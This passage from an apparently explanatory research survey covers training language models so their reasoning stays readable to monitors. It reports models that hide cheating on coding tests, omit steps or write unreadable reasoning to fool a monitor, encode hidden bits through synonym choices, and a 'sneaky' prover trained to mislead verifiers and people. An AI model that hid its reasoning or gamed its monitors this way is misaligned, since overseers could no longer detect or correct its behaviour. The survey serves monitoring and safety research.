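With these two rewards, the 3B model learned to leave steps out. The monitor rejected almost all of its reasoning, but the model's accuracy on the equations fell from nearly 100% to about 60%. Anwar and colleagues then trained the model five times with the information reward added. In one run, the model did not fool the monitor, but wrote out nearly every step and solved almost all the equations. Three runs partly succeeded at both aims. In the last, the model wrote reasoning that the monitor could not read. This run had by far the highest information estimate, but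 the model failed at the equations.

Unlike in the other runs, the monitor in the unreadable run was also told to accept reasoning with missing steps, so leaving steps out was less useful for fooling it. With the same monitor instructions, a 7B model responded to the information reward by writing reasoning that the monitor could follow. The unreadable result is therefore a single case, from a small model, under conditions designed to provoke it.

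In theory, a model could still learn to reason in a private code. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the reward discourages a model from leaving reasoning out but not from encoding it, because the model scores the information under its own distribution. The model is in effect its own co-trained decoder, so a private code can receive as much reward as plain English. They suggest scoring the information with another model instead, but leave this to future work. The small model did not develop a successful private code here because it could not reason in one, and a more capable model may not have that limitation.

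### A penalty for changing what the reasoning means

In October 2026, the same lead authors returned to the problem in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026). They use the estimate in a separate training stage, after a model has learned its task. They concentrate the reward on the least informative chains of thought and limit how far the model's answers to a given prompt and chain of thought may move from the original model's. If the model gives an existing text a new meaning, that text leads to different answers, and the limit penalises this change.

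They tested this on an MBPP model that had already learned to hide its cheating. This time they reported separately how often the monitor caught hacks and how often it raised false alarms, which avoids the problem with overall accuracy.

| | Before | Information reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Programs that pass all tests | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
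| Hacks the monitor catches | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| False alarms on other programs | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

With the information reward alone, the monitor caught over half of the remaining hacks, but only about one alarm in four was justified. Around two thirds of the programs failed even the visible tests, so much of the fall in hacking came from programs that did not work at all. Adding the penalty raised the share of justified alarms to nearly four in five and cut the share of programs that failed the visible tests to a quarter. But undetected hacks made up about 17% of all programs with the penalty, compared with 5% without it.

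The method also restored some of the reasoning that GPT-OSS-120B had lost when it was trained to be brief. On GPQA, it reversed 56% of the drop in a combined score for coverage and legibility while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics problems not used in training, it reversed 24% of the drop.

No independent team seems to have tested the information reward yet. Yan and Hewitt confirm the problem this reward addresses, but propose a different remedy. They show a language model examples of responses with high and low rewards, ask it to describe what the reward favours, and include that description in the prompts during training. The trained models then mentioned the flawed reward in their reasoning more often, which raised monitorability by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. This approach depends on the language model describing the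 reward well enough, and doesn't use mutual information.

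## How should an objective for readable representations be written?

When a model scores its reasoning with its own probabilities, a private code can get as much reward as plain English. So whether an objective favours readable messages depends on whose probabilities it uses and whether training can change them.

### Who has to adapt

In the variational identity, H(S) plus the decoder's average log score equals the mutual information minus a KL term that measures how far the decoder misreads the code. A decoder trained together with the encoder can learn whatever code the encoder uses, which can bring that term to zero. All 40,320 of the hospital robot's codes can therefore score the full 3 bits.

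With a frozen reader, only the encoder can reduce the misreading term, so it has to adopt the reader's code. If training cannot change the private state, H(S) is constant, and the best encoder sends, for each state s, the message m with the highest r(s|m), the probability the reader gives to s after seeing m. For the reader who gives each word's dictionary meaning a probability of 0.93, the dictionary code scores 2.90 bits, higher than any other code. Swapping the meanings of two words lowers the score to 1.26 bits.

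Even with a frozen reader, the reward does not penalise re-encodings for which r(s|T(m)) = r(s|m). Suppose the robot can say "pharmacy" or "dispensary", and the reader treats the two words alike. The robot could use one for urgent errands and the other for routine ones. The reader predicts the room equally well either way, so the reward does not penalise this hidden bit.

The reader may also know codes that the people the representation is meant for do not. In an equation-solving experiment, Anwar and colleagues tried to provoke hidden reasoning with a prompt that encouraged the model to reason in diverse languages. The model switched languages, but the monitor could read them well. A reward based on that monitor would not have protected a person who reads only English against the switch.

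Anwar and colleagues suggest that developers can improve a monitor by adapting it to samples of the model's reasoning and answers. This makes sense for catching misbehaviour. But if the adapted monitor also supplies the reward and keeps adapting, it is a co-trained decoder and can learn to read a private code as the model develops one.

If training can change the private state, a reward that leaves out H(S) has another loophole, because the robot could earn a perfect score by always going to the same room. Including H(S) closes this loophole but rewards the robot for varying its destinations. Freezing the system under study, as Anthropic did for its natural language autoencoders, avoids both problems but doesn't help when the goal is to train that system.

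### Scoring reasoning with the monitor's probabilities

Anwar and colleagues expect their untested alternative, calculating the information reward with another model such as the monitor, to be harder to estimate and optimise. With the monitor's probabilities q, the estimate for one of the 16 responses becomes

ln q(oᵢ|x,zᵢ) − ln [(1/16) Σₖ q(oᵢ|x,zₖ)].

The identity shows what this would reward. Let q̄(o|x) be the monitor's average forecast over the model's chains of thought for a prompt. With many samples instead of 16, the expected reward is

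I(O;Z|X) − E[KL(π(o|x,z) ‖ q(o|x,z))] + E[KL(π(o|x) ‖ q̄(o|x))].

The middle term is the information gap, which the original reward leaves out. The last term corrects for errors that the monitor would make on average anyway. Because KL divergence is convex, this correction is never larger than the information gap, so the reward never exceeds the mutual information. If the monitor cannot read a text, such as one written in a private code, and its forecasts stay the same whatever the text contains, the reward is zero.

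This version would be demanding in practice, because the monitor must assign a probability to each complete answer, which may be a whole program. It also does not stop the monitor from copying an answer stated in the text. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) gave one model's chains of thought to a second model, which had to answer immediately. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the second model's success depended largely on whether the text already stated the answer. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the second model's own competence mattered more. So a frozen monitor may predict an answer well without following the reasoning.

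### Five ways to score a message

Training can use several frozen readers instead of one, and another model can paraphrase each message before they read it. The encoder then gets little reward for wording that only one reader understands or that loses its meaning when paraphrased. Researchers should keep other readers out of training and use them to test whether the improvement carries over.

| What scores the message | What it rewards | What it still permits | What it costs |
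|---|---|---|---|
| True mutual information | Any code that keeps the private states distinct | Every invertible re-encoding | Nobody can compute it for a large network |
| Co-trained decoder | Codes that the decoder can learn | Private codes shared by encoder and decoder | A second model to train |
| One frozen reader | Messages that this reader already understands | Its quirks, languages only it knows, hidden choices between synonyms | Forecasts from the reader, and poor scores for states it has no words for |
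| Several frozen readers with paraphrasing, tested on held-out readers | Meanings that survive rewording and that the readers share | Quirks that all the readers share, and side messages in extra claims | Many forecasts and rewrites, and some lost detail |
| Human readers | Messages that these people interpret correctly | Side messages, and codes that the participants have learned | Time, money and noisy judgements |

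Only the last row measures human-decodability directly, but collecting a million human judgements would take 12,500 hours if each took 45 seconds. Models will therefore probably supply most of the training signal, with people checking a sample.

### Training for a specified decoder family

Training for a particular class of decoders goes back at least to 2020. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, replaced both mutual informations in the information bottleneck with V-information. They minimise

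−I_V(Z→Y) + β I_V(Z→N),

where Y is the label and N is an arbitrary labelling of examples within one class, and they average the second term over many such labellings. Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs. One classifier learns that distinction, while three or four others try to learn random labels among the cats or among the dogs. The encoder trains to help the first classifier and frustrate the rest. The penalty therefore removes surplus information only if decoders in V could use it.

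To test the effect of the decoder family, Dubois and colleagues trained an image encoder for classifiers of one width, froze it, and trained new classifiers of various widths on its output. Classifiers did best when the encoder was trained for their own width, and worst when it was trained for a much wider classifier, because they could not separate the classes. The results also depended on the family used for the penalty. The average log loss was 1.38 with the matching family, 1.47 with a smaller one, 1.74 with a larger one, and 4.62 without the penalty.

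These results suggest that training for a reader stronger than the intended one can make a representation less useful. Each new classifier learned to read the representation from labelled examples, so "decodable" here means that a network of a certain size can learn the code. The results therefore do not show that a representation matched to its intended reader suits people.

### Prover–verifier games

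In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained one language model to write solutions that a smaller one could check, and tested the results on people. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the problems were grade-school mathematics with known answers. The large model, the prover, earned reward in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the small model, the verifier, rated as convincing, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier rated as convincing.

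Each round started with training the verifier to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and earlier rounds. The prover then trained against this verifier, with a small penalty for moving away from its original writing. In the next round, the verifier started again from its original weights, with the latest solutions added to its training data.

The comparison was a prover trained only to give correct answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones. In the game, however, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, they judged these solutions about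 as well as the original model's, and the helpful prover was substantially more accurate than that model.

The verifier adapts during training. The sneaky prover makes some private codes less useful, because it can copy any easily produced signal that a solution is correct. Restarting the verifier may also prevent a code from building up over many rounds. But neither mechanism requires the helpful prover to write for people, and Kirchner and colleagues found it surprising that legibility to small models seemed to transfer to humans. They also found that training went less well with a different reward that put correctness before convincingness. They suspect that the two provers adopted distinct styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics.

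The verifier's size also affected the results. Training behaved similarly for verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak, poorly legible provers. Provers trained with a verifier of their own size produced accurate but poorly legible solutions, which fits Dubois and colleagues' result for overly strong decoders. However, Kirchner and colleagues cannot rule out that badly chosen training settings caused this.

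Training also improved the sneaky prover. Its mistakes became subtler, and in a pilot study people became worse at spotting them. The study had design flaws, but the method does also produce a model trained to mislead.

### Correct predictions or approval

Training against a monitor can teach a model to conceal what it is doing, as OpenAI's 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring found. The danger is greatest when the reward is for approval. A reward for correct prediction creates different incentives:

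| What the model does | What its reasoning leads the monitor to expect | Reward for approval | Reward for correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | An honest solution | 1 | 1 |
| Solves the problem | Cheating | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats | An honest solution | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats | Cheating | 0 | 1 |

When an objective rewards correct prediction instead of approval, a model that cheats gets the highest reward by revealing the cheating rather than hiding it, though the reward does not discourage the cheating itself. Anwar and colleagues tested an oracle reward of this kind, but it requires the correct label for every response.

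Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct. In each round, the prover eventually learned to write convincing but mostly wrong solutions. Retraining the verifier on these solutions made it more robust, but people's accuracy in judging solutions did not change significantly. This result also comes from a flawed pilot study, so it is only weak evidence that approval is a worse signal for human legibility.

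Developers can also hide the reasoning from graders. OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought. This removes the direct incentive to write reasoning that pleases a grader, but it also prevents those graders from rewarding readable reasoning. It does not guarantee honest reasoning either, as the BigMath and Lean4 results with the task reward alone showed.

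### Predicting what the model would do elsewhere

A private state such as a motive usually has no label, so nobody can score a reader's prediction of it. Researchers can instead ask the reader to predict observable behaviour. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model's reasoning when it lets another model, the simulator, predict the first model's answer to a different question. They get the correct label by running the first model on that question.

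In one version, the original question contains a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the second question omits it. The simulator sees the original question, reasoning and answer, and predicts the model's answer to the second question. To help the simulator, the reasoning must correctly indicate whether the cue changed the answer. Stating the original answer is not enough, because the second answer may differ. The reward does not depend on whether the model relies on cues, so a trained model may still defer to professors as much as before.

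If the reasoning leads the simulator to a wrong prediction, the model rewrites it, making up to ten attempts to find a version that leads to the correct one. Training makes reasoning that produces correct predictions more likely and reasoning that produces wrong ones less likely. It also weights examples differently depending on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone.

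This improved the monitor's score on questions with cues by 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The score combines the share of influenced answers that the monitor detects with the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. Prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points on more general variations, such as asking for the least instead of the most. The improvement also did not generalise to cues that argue against an answer. The rewriting prompt instructs the model to state that a cue influenced it, so the model may have learned to report one kind of influence more than to describe its reasoning in general.

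### States without ordinary words

Even with a label, there may be no familiar words for the state. Kirchner and colleagues point out that people easily recognise a face but struggle to say how they know whose it is. A frozen reader makes this problem worse, because the best encoder always sends the message with the highest r(s|m), even if that probability is low. If the robot goes somewhere that has no name, it may say "laundry" because no available word scores higher, and the reader will confidently expect it in the laundry.

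Longer messages may help if the robot can describe the place. Otherwise, designers can write a glossary before training and give it to both the frozen reader and the people that reader represents. This fixes the meanings of new terms, but any claim that people can read the messages has to include the time they need to learn the glossary.

### Exploiting the reader's quirks

An encoder may find strange strings that the reader model happens to associate with the right state. Its gain from using them is limited because no message can have a log score above zero, which corresponds to a probability of 1. If the reader model gives the right state a probability of 0.93 after a plain word, a strange string can add at most 0.10 bits to the score. If that probability is only 0.5, a strange string can add up to 1 bit. The possible gain is therefore largest where the reader model interprets plain language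 least accurately.

Averaging the log scores of several readers reduces the incentive to exploit one reader's quirks. Suppose a string makes one reader certain of the right state, but a second reader gives that state a probability of only one eighth. The string's average score is 1.40 bits lower than that of a plain word that leads both readers to give the right state a probability of 0.93. Exploiting a quirk that both readers share would still raise the average score, and models trained on similar data may share many quirks.

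Another defence is to retrain the reader on messages that fooled it. When Kirchner and colleagues attacked their verifiers with newly trained sneaky provers, later verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the last of the five rounds. But retraining lets the reader learn the encoder's code. A compromise is to retrain some readers and keep others frozen to check that the messages remain readable.

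### The cost to performance

Readability can also make a system less capable. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that Kirchner and colleagues' prover was 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested that using one model to solve the problem and another to turn its working into a readable justification might avoid this loss. They also warned that training the chain of thought directly could make a model hide its intentions.

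Kim and Lee built such a system. They first train a solver for correctness, then keep it fixed while they train a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. The translator must keep the solver's answer, and it loses reward if it makes a wrong answer unusually convincing.

| Model | Accuracy on grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
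| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation barely reduced accuracy. The ordinary game may instead have done badly because its prover could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They also call a translation faithful if it gives the same answer as the solver, so a clear proof can count as faithful even if it has nothing to do with how the solver reached that answer. Such a system can help people check an answer, but it may reveal nothing about the private state.

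### What to report beside a mutual-information score

Four measurements would show whether people can use the information in a message. The table applies them to the robot's messages, using the reader who gives dictionary meanings a probability of 0.93 and ignores strings it does not recognise. The target is the room in the first three rows and whether the errand is urgent in the last. The robot encodes urgency by choosing between synonyms.

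| Code | Mutual information (bits) | Reader's gain (bits) | Gain for a decoder that knows the code (bits) | That decoder's gain after paraphrasing (bits) | Reader's best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary words | 3 | 2.90 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Invented strings, which the paraphraser drops | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 12.5% |
| Wrong room names, by a fixed rule | 3 | −3.64 | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| Choice of synonym | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

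The reader's gain is the usable information for a named reader, if that reader is free to ignore messages that would mislead it. If the reader is a language model, the objective should specify its instructions as well as the model. In the equation experiment, the monitor still wrongly rejected 80% of a 7B model's reasoning after training with the information reward. When Anwar and colleagues told the monitor to accept missing steps and repeated the training, the reward almost fully restored the monitor's accuracy. The choice of weak reader may matter less. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) ranks models by how well weaker ones can use their reasoning, and finds that the rankings are stable across readers and data sets. The rankings also somewhat predict monitorability in mathematics and logic.

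In the last row of the table, the shortfall against a stronger decoder is one bit, but the same messages would look perfectly readable if the target were the room. Auditors should therefore include targets that the designers did not intend the messages to reveal.

The wrong room names pass the paraphrase test. Anwar and colleagues, writing on steganography, say that an earlier detection method from Anthropic misses codes that survive paraphrasing. The table therefore also includes a decoder that knows the code.

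Finally, researchers should score readers' conclusions against the true state, or against behaviour if the state has no label. They should also give some readers only the answer, as Hase and Potts do, and others the reasoning with the stated answer removed. If readers do equally well with or without the reasoning, it has not helped them, and if they do worse with it, it has misled them.
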